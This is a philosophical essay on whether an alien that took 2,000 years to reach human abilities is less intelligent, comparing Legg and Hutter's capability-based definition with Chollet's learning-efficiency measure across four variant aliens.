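# Is an alien with human abilities less intelligent if it took far longer to train?

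## The case of the slow-trained alien

Intelligence is, roughly, the mental power that lets people and some animals reason, solve problems and learn. Psychologists have tried for more than a century to define it more exactly, and they still disagree about the place of learning in it, among other things. Some definitions describe what a mind can do, and others describe how easily it learns to do it. In *Universal Intelligence*, a survey of such definitions, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the difference by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes in reasoning and action that an adult would know to avoid. Among people of the same age, quick learning and high ability often go together, so the choice between the two kinds of definition seldom matters much. It does matter for an imaginary alien that has human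 abilities but took far longer to train.

A human takes 20 years to reach adult abilities, and an alien takes 2,000 years to reach the same abilities. The alien can then read a contract, plan a journey, follow a proof, notice that a friend is upset, and do anything else an adult human can do. Is it less intelligent than the human?

The figure for human training is approximate. Dobrev (2013), in *Comparison between the two definitions of AI*, treats the first eighteen years of human life as training, and *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, puts it at about two decades. Only the ratio of 100 to 1 matters here, not the exact number of years. "Training period" means all the time from an agent's start until it has adult abilities, including time spent on growth, play, school or sleep.

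This case stipulates that the alien's abilities match a human's, which is unlikely. *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?* points out that aliens about as technologically advanced as humans might be worse at walking and better at swimming, or better at poker and worse at abstract mathematics. Such aliens would be hard to rank against humans for reasons unrelated to their training. The alien in this case therefore has exactly the same strengths and weaknesses as a human, so only its learning is left to argue about.

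The case has no known author, but two published examples are close to it. The first, in Hand's *The concept of intelligence* (2007), is about people. Hand argues against an idea he finds in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, that acting intelligently is simply acting competently. He says one needs to know how quickly or easily a person acquired a competence before treating it as a sign of intelligence, and that it is no such sign in someone who needed "an abnormally long period of instruction". Hand is describing how English speakers use the word "intelligent" about one another, and much of his evidence comes from classrooms, where the pupils share a species and grow up at roughly the same rate. His argument seems to count against the alien, but it leaves open whether the usage carries over to a creature with a 2,000-year childhood.

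Dobrev uses the example of a robot that needs a thousand years to learn to sweep the floor to compare two definitions of artificial intelligence he had proposed earlier. Under the first, a program only has to do no worse than a human over an endless life. A program this slow passes, because a thousand years of bad sweeping make no difference over an endless life. The second definition scores the program over a fixed lifespan with no allowance for training, so it fails. Dobrev prefers the second result because such a robot would be useless to anyone who wanted a clean floor. But his objection is to a robot that cannot sweep yet. The alien has already finished its training, so the open question is whether the time it took still makes it less intelligent.

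### Four aliens

The alien may have trained for 2,000 years because it needed 100 times as much experience as a human child, or it may have needed no more experience than a child and taken longer for some other reason. Experience here means the information an agent receives while learning, such as the sentences it hears, the faces it sees, and the corrections it gets when it makes mistakes in arithmetic. Two pupils can get the same experience of a subject from the same forty lessons, even if one takes them in a month and the other over two years. In either case, the cause of the alien's long training may have ended with its childhood or may still affect it, so there are four possible aliens to consider.

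The slow-clock alien needs no more experience than a human but thinks 100 times more slowly, both during training and afterwards. A question that a person answers in three seconds takes it five minutes. The slow-growing alien also needs no more experience than a human, but its body and brain take 2,000 years to mature. Once grown, it thinks and learns at the human pace. The slow-once alien needed 100 times as much experience as a human to reach adult abilities, but it now learns new things at the human rate. For example, it had to hear 100 times as many words before it could talk properly. The slow-always alien needed the same amount of experience as the slow-once alien to reach adult abilities, and it still needs 100 times as much as a human to learn each new skill.

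Learning to drive makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a person needs 30 hours at the wheel.

| Alien | What it needs more of in training | How it performs after training | What learning to drive costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-clock | Time | As well as a human, but 100 times more slowly | 3,000 hours, for a human's amount of practice |
| Slow-growing | Time | As well and as fast as a human | 30 hours |
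| Slow-once | Experience, and therefore time | As well and as fast as a human | 30 hours |
| Slow-always | Experience, and therefore time | As well and as fast as a human at what it has already learned | 3,000 hours, for 100 times a human's practice |

The slow-clock and slow-always aliens both take 3,000 hours to learn to drive, so training time alone doesn't distinguish them, but the distance they drive does. If the human learner covers 600 miles in 30 hours, the slow-clock alien also covers 600 miles, driving very slowly on an empty road, while the slow-always alien covers 60,000.

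One contributor to *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes that humans learn to drive in 30 hours, arguing that the lessons only adjust what two decades of upbringing have already put in place. On that view, the slow-once alien's 30 hours build on 2,000 years of preparation, and it matches the human learner only if one starts counting at the first lesson.

### What "human-equivalent abilities" includes

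An ability, in the plain sense, is something an agent can do if it tries and conditions are normal. A skill is an ability to do a particular kind of thing well, usually after practice, as with chess, surgery or Portuguese. Skills matter here because, as Pavese assumes in *Intelligence Socialism*, skilful behaviour is a visible manifestation of intelligence. An adult human has many skills, and the alien has the same ones.

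Adults can also learn new skills. A woman of forty who has never touched a cello can take it up and play simple pieces within a year or two. It is unclear whether this capacity to learn counts as one of her present abilities. If human abilities include learning new things at the human rate, the slow-always alien lacks a rather important one and does not fit the description of the case. It does fit if they include only what an agent can do without further learning.

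Hand noticed the same ambiguity in schools. A teacher who credits a pupil with "high ability" in a subject may mean that the pupil has already reached a high level in it, which Hand calls competence, or that the pupil learns it easily, which he calls aptitude. Often a pupil has both, and the ambiguity does no harm. But a pupil can have aptitude without competence, which is why teachers can speak sensibly of able underachievers. The slow-always alien is the reverse case, with all the competence of an adult human but very little of the aptitude.

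There is some reason to put learning on the list. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on how much data language-learning machines need, argues that a system bad at learning may have particular capabilities worth calling intelligent but probably lacks general intelligence, because the capacity to learn is an important part of intelligence. But adding "can learn" to the list isn't enough, because the slow-always alien can learn the cello with 100 times the practice. The entry has to state a rate. Legg and Hutter frame the choice as one of time scale, asking whether an agent must be able to deal with a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. The slow-always alien does as well as the human on tasks it has already mastered, and it can eventually do as well on new ones if it lives long enough. It falls behind only when it has a short time to learn a new task.

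The slow-clock alien raises a smaller version of the same difficulty. It can do everything an adult human can do if there is no time limit, but while it can work out where a ball will land, it cannot catch one. The slow-growing and slow-once aliens have human abilities on any reading of the phrase, so if either is less intelligent than a human, the reason must be in its past.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

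In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill. Legg and Hutter give the example of adolescents, who may have about as much fluid intelligence as adults but less crystallized intelligence because they have less experience. In these terms, the alien seems at first to have a human's crystallized intelligence but little fluid intelligence.

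The slow-once alien already shows that this is too quick, since nothing about its present reasoning or learning falls short of a human's. Even for the slow-always alien the diagnosis does not follow. A typical test of fluid intelligence, Raven's progressive matrices, shows a short sequence of shapes and asks which of several candidates continues the pattern. The test calls for an answer on the spot. Adult humans can give one, so the alien can too, even if the list of its abilities leaves out learning altogether. In people, fluid intelligence correlates with learning, but working out an unfamiliar puzzle and needing few lessons are different feats, and an imaginary creature can have the first without the second. (The border between them is not sharp. A long enough puzzle requires some learning along the way, and there the slow-always alien would begin to struggle.)

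A second distinction in Legg and Hutter, between static and dynamic tests, comes closer to capturing how the aliens differ. Standard intelligence tests are static. They measure what a person knows and how well the person solves one-off problems, and they measure the capacity to learn only indirectly, through the knowledge the person has acquired. In a dynamic test, the tester acts as a teacher, setting a series of problems, giving feedback after each attempt and observing how the subject adapts. All four aliens would get the human score on a static test with no time limit. A dynamic test would identify the slow-always alien, which would need far more rounds of feedback than a human to improve by the same amount. Neither kind of test would distinguish the slow-growing or the slow-once alien from a human, so an examiner would need to know how long their training took.

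### Sample efficiency and priors

Sample efficiency is how few examples an agent needs to reach a given level of skill. A child who can recognize giraffes after seeing two pictures is more sample-efficient at that task than a child who needs twenty. During training, the slow-once and slow-always aliens have a hundredth of a human's sample efficiency. The slow-clock and slow-growing aliens have the same sample efficiency as a human, even though they take centuries to train.

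Priors are the knowledge and dispositions that an agent has before the learning under comparison begins. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) uses language as its example. Human children acquire language orders of magnitude faster than chimpanzees, but infants seem to start with some disposition to learn it. Researchers still debate how much this disposition contributes, and anyone who thinks it contributes a lot may find the child's speed less impressive. Priors might likewise explain the alien's slowness. Suppose that human infants inherit much that the slow-once alien had to learn, such as that objects persist when out of sight or that voices are worth attending to. Some of the alien's extra experience then made up for a poorer start, and the human's 20 years do not include the work that evolution had already done. Low sample efficiency can therefore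 result from poor learning ability or from weaker priors, and the length of the training period does not reveal which.

Three views of intelligence bear on the alien. On the capability view, intelligence is what an agent can do, however it gained that ability. Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, fits this view. On the learning-efficiency view, intelligence is how much skill an agent gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes this idea from the computer scientist François Chollet. On the two-quantity view, ability and learning efficiency are separate quantities, and neither alone is intelligence.

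## The view that intelligence is what an agent can do

An observer who met the slow-once alien as an adult, knowing nothing of its childhood, could work with it for years without finding anything it did worse than a human. On the capability view, that observer knows enough to judge the alien's intelligence. The 2,000 years of training explain how it got its abilities, but they are no reason to consider it less intelligent.

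People usually want to know how intelligent someone is so they know what to expect. A patient choosing between two surgeons cares about the judgments each will make during the operation. The capability view also avoids two problems. If length of training counted as well as ability, two advisers could differ in intelligence even though they would give the same advice on every question, and nobody could tell which was more intelligent without finding out how long each had trained.

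It also allows comparison between minds with very different origins. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies and robots, which have no common schooling and hardly any common abilities. Many of the psychologists' definitions they reviewed described an individual pursuing goals in surroundings it did not fully know in advance, and they drew on these for their phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. They left out planning, abstract thought and quick learning because they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and another creature might produce the same effect with capacities that humans lack.

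### Legg and Hutter's formula

In Legg and Hutter's mathematical version of their definition, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after several rounds and changes the guess.

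The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score in one environment shows only skill at one thing, so the formula adds up the scores over every environment whose rule a computer could in principle calculate:

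Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the four numbers equally well and continues with 58. Because simpler environments have more weight, an agent that expects simple patterns does better overall than one that does not.

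They call the sum Υ the agent's universal intelligence, and it depends heavily on breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed should score higher, since most environments have some regularity that the program can exploit.

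Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that such definitions are too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and jumping spiders vary their hunting to suit their prey, yet few people consider either very intelligent. Chen doubts that requiring a wide range of environments helps, because these animals already cope with varied conditions. But the formula covers a far wider range than any animal's habitat does, including coin games and number series, at which a tardigrade would do no better than chance.

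Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Even the human score is unknown, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether it might be fairly modest, given how much of the brain is specialized for human senses. But comparing the alien with a human doesn't require knowing their scores. Two agents that would act the same way after every possible history are the same π, and they get the same score because the formula has no term for how an agent came to follow its rule.

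### Brains, data and other costs

Some definitions of intelligence include a limit on resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, defines it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". The condition adds nothing if every real agent has limited resources anyway. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent merely because they had computing power to spare. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human. Nobody would call it more intelligent than a human for having a much smaller brain.

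The alien's case is the reverse of the rat's. If the rat gets no extra credit for reaching human abilities with a small brain, it is hard to see why the alien should lose credit for reaching them after a long training. Legg and Hutter do care about efficiency, but they describe it as the intelligence achieved per unit of computing resources, so one has to measure intelligence before calculating efficiency. In those terms, the alien is as intelligent as a human but much less efficient.

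The rat analogy fits the slow-growing alien, which used up only time, better than the slow-once alien, which also used up data. Legg and Hutter are speaking of computing resources, and they add that their measure does test how quickly an agent learns from data, so the analogy does not settle the slow-once alien's case. Elsewhere they go further, saying that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as a problem allows, since an agent with unlimited time might succeed just by trying a vast number of solutions.

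Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, leaves learning out of the definition. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. A program that has seen drawings in a film studio's style is intelligent with respect to that style if judges cannot tell its drawings from the studio's, within a chosen margin of error. Ng then describes a large language model that reliably gives correct answers to a certain kind of problem, and supposes that someone fixes its internal parameters and makes its computation fully deterministic, so that it can never learn again. Ng still counts the model as intelligent in that domain because its answers are as good as before, and would also count systems that rely heavily on memorized examples. Ng treats how fast a system acquires its skill as a separate dimension.

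The view that intelligence is what an agent can do has some merit. A chess master who could never learn another opening would still play chess at a master's level. The view is less convincing as an account of general intelligence, because a frozen model, which can no longer learn, remains as capable only while the problems stay the same. An adult human who could no longer learn would fail at more tasks every year.

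### A duplicate with no past

The strongest argument for ignoring training is a thought experiment that doesn't depend on any formula. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, whom he called Swampman, walks out of the swamp and carries on just as Davidson would have.

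Suppose two adults are physically identical, but one had 20 years of schooling and the other came into being a moment ago, as Swampman did. They would find the same loophole in a contract and improve at the same rate if given the same cello lessons. Anyone who ranks one as more intelligent must be relying on their different histories, because no difference in intelligence will ever show in what they do.

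The argument doesn't depend on the accident. Suppose instead that the second adult took 2,000 years to reach exactly the same physical state as the first. That adult is a slow-growing or a slow-once alien, depending on what took up the time. By the same reasoning, neither alien is less intelligent than the human. This reasoning doesn't cover the slow-always alien, which will learn the cello more slowly than a human from now on and so cannot be a human's duplicate.

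Davidson himself held that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it lacks the past dealings with people and things that would connect its words to the world. It cannot recognize Davidson's friends, for example, since it has never met them. Some mental attributes do depend on the past. Nobody can remember a wedding they did not attend. But intelligence seems more like strength, and an accidental copy of a weightlifter could lift whatever the weightlifter can, despite never having trained. Even if Davidson is right, Swampman's problem is that it has no history at all, whereas the alien has had 2,000 years to meet people and learn what their words refer to.

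Hand observes that in ordinary speech, an abnormally long period of instruction counts against calling someone intelligent. This is evidence against the capability view, but a defender can explain it without treating training history as part of intelligence. A teacher who hears that a pupil took three years over a one-year course will expect the pupil to be slow with the next course too, and calling someone intelligent normally implies that they will learn quickly. The two duplicates, however, should be expected to learn equally fast from now on.

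### When the counting starts

Any measure of what an agent achieves over time needs a starting date. Legg and Hutter use two agents to illustrate how much timing can matter. The first quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The second explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has earned about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at cycle 640 and is ahead from then on. Which does better depends on how much an early reward is worth compared with a late one.

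A common way to compare the two is to discount later rewards at a constant rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that a human earns nothing for the first 20 years and the full reward every year after that, forever, and that the alien does the same after 2,000 years. At a discount of 1% a year, each year's reward is worth 0.99 times the previous year's. Counting from birth, the human's rewards are worth 0.99^20 times those of an agent that earns the full reward from the start, and the alien's are worth 0.99^2000 times as much.

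| Counting starts at | Discount per year | Human's share of possible value | Alien's share of possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 1% | 0.82 | 0.000000002 |
| Birth | 0.01% | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| Adulthood | Either rate | 1 | 1 |

At the higher rate the alien is practically worthless, and at the lower rate it does as well as the human did at the higher one. These rates are only illustrative. Legg and Hutter consider constant discounting and reject it, because any fixed rate limits how far ahead an agent will look. At 1% a year the limit is about 100 years, which is too short for some tasks. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence that didn't require each user to choose a rate. They regard it as better to divide the reward in cycle i by i squared. With one cycle a year, the human would then keep about 3% of the possible value and the alien about 0.03%. If the cycles were days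 or seconds, both shares would be smaller, but the human's would still be about 100 times the alien's.

In the end they drop discounting and instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent lives, so each environment has its own schedule of rewards. In one of their examples, the agent has to alternate between two actions, and the reward halves with every cycle. An agent that earns nothing until it catches on after cycle 20 has missed all but about a millionth of the total. Another environment might give no reward for 3,000 years and then all of it at once, in which case the alien would lose nothing by its late start. If scoring starts at birth, the alien loses reward in environments that give it early and gains no advantage over the human in the others, so it scores lower.

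Someone who holds the capability view need not accept that ranking, because the newborn alien and the adult alien are different agents. They would act differently in the same situation, so each has its own π and its own score. The question is about an alien that already has human abilities, so the agent to test is the adult, which scores the same as the human.

If an agent's intelligence is what it can do after training, then a child is less intelligent than the adult she will become, and a good education makes people more intelligent as well as better informed. The first implication is easy to accept, the second perhaps less so. Legg and Hutter make the second easier to accept by requiring that an agent be able to use its knowledge. A library holds a great deal of information but isn't intelligent by their definition, because it doesn't use that information to achieve goals.

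### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that whether an agent is intelligent depends on how it produces its performance, not only on the performance itself. The Turing test judges a machine by its performance. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, so the result depends on how easily the judge is fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence. It stores a reply for every course that a conversation of limited length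 could take, and it looks up the right one.

Legg and Hutter answer that an agent with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that it makes no difference to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Their answer is consistent, but anyone who shares Block's intuition about the machine will find it hard to accept.

Another reply is based on the size of the table. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that it would be finite but much too large for the observable universe, because each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of possible histories. He cites an estimate of about 10^122 bits as the upper limit for any observable process. A table covering every exchange of a little over 400 bits, or about 50 typed characters, would already have that many entries. No real conversationalist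 can work this way. A program compact enough to exist would need to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason, much as we would expect of a mind. Aaronson reports this as a reply that critics made to John Searle, who had argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. He finds the reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it.

The reply from size is hard to combine with Legg and Hutter's view of resources. If the table lacks intelligence because it is so large, then the resources an agent uses do bear on its intelligence. One way to reconcile the two is to treat size only as evidence. When something the size of a person keeps up an open-ended conversation, it must be working out its answers, so one can infer the reasoning from the performance. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, offers a different defence, arguing that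 the machine is disqualified by its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

Whichever reply is best, the alien is not a machine of this kind. Its 2,000 years of training last about 63 billion seconds, so if it had memorized one remark and one answer every second, it would have 63 billion answers. A vocabulary of 1,000 words yields 10^30 strings of ten words, and even if only one in a billion makes sense, that leaves 10^21 sentences. An adult human understands sentences that nobody has said before, and by stipulation the alien does too, so it cannot be relying on a stored list.

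Block himself would call the alien intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave just as humans do, write for human journals and enjoy human films, but have very different psychological mechanisms. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. If his argument succeeds, it shows that some things that behave like us do not think, but it gives no reason to rank one thinker below another for taking longer to learn.

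### The slow-always alien

Ng could call the alien that always learns slowly as intelligent as a human in the domains it has mastered, and assess its learning separately. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the alien scores lower than a human because an agent must learn how each environment works while its rewards are already being counted.

A human and an alien might both learn a new card game in which a beginner wins one game in five and a skilled player wins three in five. If the human becomes skilled after 100 games and the alien after 10,000, the human wins about 5,960 of the first 10,000 games and the alien about 2,000. Over a million games, the totals are 599,960 and 596,000, a gap of less than 1%. The alien therefore earns much less reward than the human in environments that give rewards early and only slightly less in those that give them late, and both kinds of environment count toward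 its score.

A defender of the capability view can therefore count learning among the abilities. The slow-always alien is then less intelligent than a human because it cannot now become good at an unfamiliar card game within 100 games, which can be tested without knowing anything about its childhood. Counting learning also somewhat weakens François Chollet's objection that an agent can gain skill just by training on more data, since an agent that gained its skills this way may still do badly at a game it has never seen.

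This brings the capability view rather close to the learning-efficiency view. Defenders of the capability view accept that an agent's current ability to learn matters, and a critic might say that this concedes the main point. But they still deny that the time and teaching an agent needed in the past matter. The slow-once alien's extra lessons and the slow-growing alien's extra centuries were a burden on whoever raised and taught them, but on the capability view they don't make the adults less intelligent.

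## The view that intelligence is how efficiently an agent learns

If two pupils speak equally good Portuguese, one after a year of lessons and the other after ten, their teacher would probably call the first more intelligent. On the learning-efficiency view, the teacher is right, because intelligence is what let the first pupil learn the same skill from fewer lessons. By that standard, an alien that needed 100 times as many lessons as a human to learn what it knows is much less intelligent than a human, regardless of what it can do now.

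### Learning in the psychologists' definitions

Psychologists held versions of this view long before anyone wrote a formula for it. *On the Relation of Intelligence to Efficiency*, an article from 1915, describes two people who start out equally good at adding columns of figures and improve equally over the same number of practice runs, though one has the best instruction available and the other has none. The article treats this as some reason to think the untaught person is more competent, because he improved by using his own intelligence, while the other relied on a teacher's knowledge, which was the product of many people's intelligence.

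In the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and its measurement*, the psychologist Colvin equated intelligence with the capacity to learn. Herbert Woodrow defined it that year as "the capacity to acquire capacity", a definition Chen quotes from a later handbook. In Woodrow's terms, speaking Portuguese is a capacity, and intelligence is whatever enabled the pupil to acquire it.

In 1963, the educational psychologist John Carroll defined a student's aptitude for a task by how much time the student needs to learn it to an acceptable standard. Carroll (1989) restates the definition with its two conditions, that the instruction and the student's motivation are both as good as possible. Without these conditions, a student with a bad teacher or no interest in the subject would look like a slow learner. Carroll first developed his model for foreign-language learning, and it describes aptitude for a particular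 task, not general intelligence. Because his definition measures time rather than amount of practice, it gives the slow-clock alien, which needs 3,000 hours at the wheel to learn to drive, very little aptitude for driving, even though the alien needs no more practice than a human.

Later definitions often include quick learning in a longer list of abilities. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson) reprints a statement that 52 researchers signed in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 to defend a controversial book about IQ. Scientists have since largely rejected the book's claims about race, but the statement's description of intelligence is more conventional. It describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and understanding complex ideas, as well as the ability to "learn quickly and learn from experience". *Intelligence*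 (Neisser, 1995), a task-force report for the American Psychological Association, gives a similar list that includes learning from experience but does not mention speed. An alien that reasons and plans like a human but learns slowly has most of the abilities on either list.

Learning arguably deserves more weight than one item in a list. Jensen (1977) imagines a Newton who lives alone on an island and never forms a concept of intelligence. He would probably form one if he had a single companion who was not his identical twin. He would notice that one of them learned more about the island in the same time, and that one picked up skills at an earlier age with much the same opportunities. He would presumably also notice if one of them built better rafts, so the story doesn't show that intelligence is only learning. But it does suggest why people care about the conditions under which someone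 gained an ability, since a better raft is less impressive if its builder had ten more years to practise.

### How to buy a skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) goes further than the psychologists' lists and equates intelligence with efficient learning. He separates the system that learns from the skill it produces. Suppose an engineer writes a program that perfectly answers one type of IQ test question. He thinks the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He attributes the intelligence to the engineer, because she could work out solutions to a vast range of other problems.

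A developer can make a program more skilful without making it better at learning, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. Chollet calls this buying performance. He describes a program that stores situations from a video game along with a good move for each, and that responds to a new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. The program never gets better at generalizing, however many examples it has. But if the developer collects enough of them, its memory will always contain a situation close to the current one, so it will play well.

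Chollet's real example is Five, a program that OpenAI trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2. Five beat top human players, but it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* points out that Five learned quickly in calendar time but very slowly in game time, since professional players need less than ten years. Five therefore needed thousands of times as much play as a human, far more than the alien's factor of 100.

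In people, skill is usually good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using a general ability that could also have been used to learn many other things. Chollet warns that this inference fails for a non-human system that gained its skill another way, and the alien may be such a system. If the slow-once alien had to be corrected 100 times as often as a child, its teachers may deserve more of the credit for what it knows, like the teacher in the 1915 article or the engineer who wrote the program.

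This is a good argument against judging a mind by its skill at a task that someone prepared it for, but it works less well against the alien. Five's play broke down when its opponents tried something unfamiliar, whereas the alien handles unfamiliar situations as well as any adult human, because that is one of the abilities they share. Chollet objects that extra data can raise skill without improving generalization. That objection doesn't apply to the slow-once alien if its 2,000 years of data gave it both a human's skills and a human's ability to generalize. The slow-always alien is more like Five, because it still needs 100 times as much training as a human to learn each new skill.

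### Chollet's formula

Chollet's formal definition begins with a learner facing a task, such as a card game. During training, the learner meets a series of situations, responds to each and receives feedback. As it goes along, it revises what Chollet calls a skill program, a fixed set of instructions for that one task. During evaluation, the final skill program has to deal with new situations without any further help from the learner. Chollet then scores the learner on how little it needed to produce a good skill program:

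Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as success, and ω is how much the person making the comparison values success at that task. For example, someone measuring human-like intelligence would give no weight to tasks that are irrelevant to human life. C is a curriculum, a sequence of situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is the probability that the learner goes through it. The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner up to θ, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score.

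GD, or generalization difficulty, measures how far a successful solution has to go beyond what training required. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A learner that kept both examples and used the label of the nearer one would get it right. GD is 0 if the simplest solution for the training cases also passes the test, and it approaches 1 as that solution becomes less useful. It also falls if the learner had the answer built in from the start, so a chess program that already contains a winning strategy scores badly, however well it plays.

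P stands for priors and E for experience. Chollet can add them because he measures both as shares of the solution. If the shortest program for playing the card game well is 1,000 bits long, and a learner's existing knowledge of suits and turn-taking supplies 400 of those bits, P is 0.4. A lesson that could supply 10 of the missing bits adds 0.01 to E. Repeating the lesson adds nothing if the learner learned those 10 bits the first time, and another 0.01 if the learner did not.

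This rule makes the formula penalize slow learning. Chollet compares a learner that absorbs enough from the first 10 steps of a 100-step course with one that needs all 100. Only the first 10 steps count as experience for the fast learner, even if it goes through the other 90, while all 100 count for the slow one. Since experience (E) is in the denominator, the slow learner scores lower.

In practice nobody can measure priors exactly, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, can learn the same tasks and can reach the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience on average to reach that level. The alien suits this procedure unusually well because it can do exactly what a human can do, which leaves only its priors in doubt. A defender of the capability view would call the alien and the human equally intelligent.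 Chollet would still compare how much experience each needed, since he holds that comparing the highest skill two systems can reach is not a comparison of intelligence.

### Years and information

Chollet's formula has no term for time. He once mentions practice time as an example of experience, but his formal definition of experience counts only relevant information that is new to the learner. The slow-clock alien receives as much of this information as a human child but takes 100 times longer to think it over. Its priors (P) and experience (E) are the same as a human's, so it gets the same score.

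The slow-growing alien also ties with the human, although less obviously. Its childhood lasts 2,000 years, so it eats far more breakfasts than a human child does. But repetition adds nothing to E once the learner has absorbed the content, and the alien has learned what breakfast is like long before the thousandth one. The alien would count as less intelligent if it had to hear the same lesson many times before it understood, but it needs no more lessons than a human.

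Chollet notes that his definition could also reward learners that acquire a skill quickly, use little computing power to acquire it, produce skills that take little computing power to use, use little energy, or run few risks along the way. He chose to leave out time and these other factors because he thinks information efficiency is the most useful measure for current AI research. He adds that information efficiency is often a rough guide to energy and risk. For example, the slow-once alien falls off a bicycle 100 times as often as a human child, so it uses much more energy and gets hurt much more often.

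Someone could add time to the definition and rank the slow-clock alien below the human, but they would have to argue that time matters to intelligence. Chollet's argument that developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more examples does not show this, because a program that thinks for longer about the same data gets no more examples.

### A simplified calculation

The slow-once and slow-always aliens do need more information. Suppose we simplify the formula so that an agent's score is 1/(P + E), where P is its priors and E is its experience. Suppose also that a human receives one unit of experience a year for 20 years, while each alien needs 2,000 units to reach the same abilities. If they all start with priors of 10, the human scores 1/30 and each alien scores 1/2,010, so the human's score is 67 times as high.

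If both species start with priors of 10,000, the human scores 1/10,020 and the alien 1/12,000, so the human's score is only 1.2 times the alien's. Their childhoods are the same as before, but they now add little to what each newborn already had. Which figure is closer to the truth depends partly on whether an agent's priors include everything it inherited through evolution.

The species might also start with different priors. If humans were born with 1,990 units and the alien with 10, each would have used 2,010 units by adulthood. They would tie, because in Chollet's formula an inherited unit counts against an agent as much as a learned one.

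All these scores measure learning from birth. We could instead start at adulthood and use a skill that neither species has yet, such as playing the cello. What each agent learned in childhood then counts as part of its priors. The human was born with 10 units of priors and now has 30. The adult alien also has 30, even though it received far more experience, because it knows exactly as much as the adult human, and P measures how much useful knowledge an agent has, not how much experience it took to gain it. Suppose that learning the cello takes a human 2 more units of experience.

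| Measured from | Human | Slow-once alien | Slow-always alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth, with priors of 10 | 1/30 | 1/2,010 | 1/2,010 |
| Birth, with priors of 10,000 | 1/10,020 | 1/12,000 | 1/12,000 |
| Adulthood, with priors of 30 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/230 |

The slow-once alien now ties with the human. The slow-always alien needs 200 units to learn the cello, so the human's score is about seven times higher. (If both had been born with priors of 10,000, the human's score would be only about 2% higher.)

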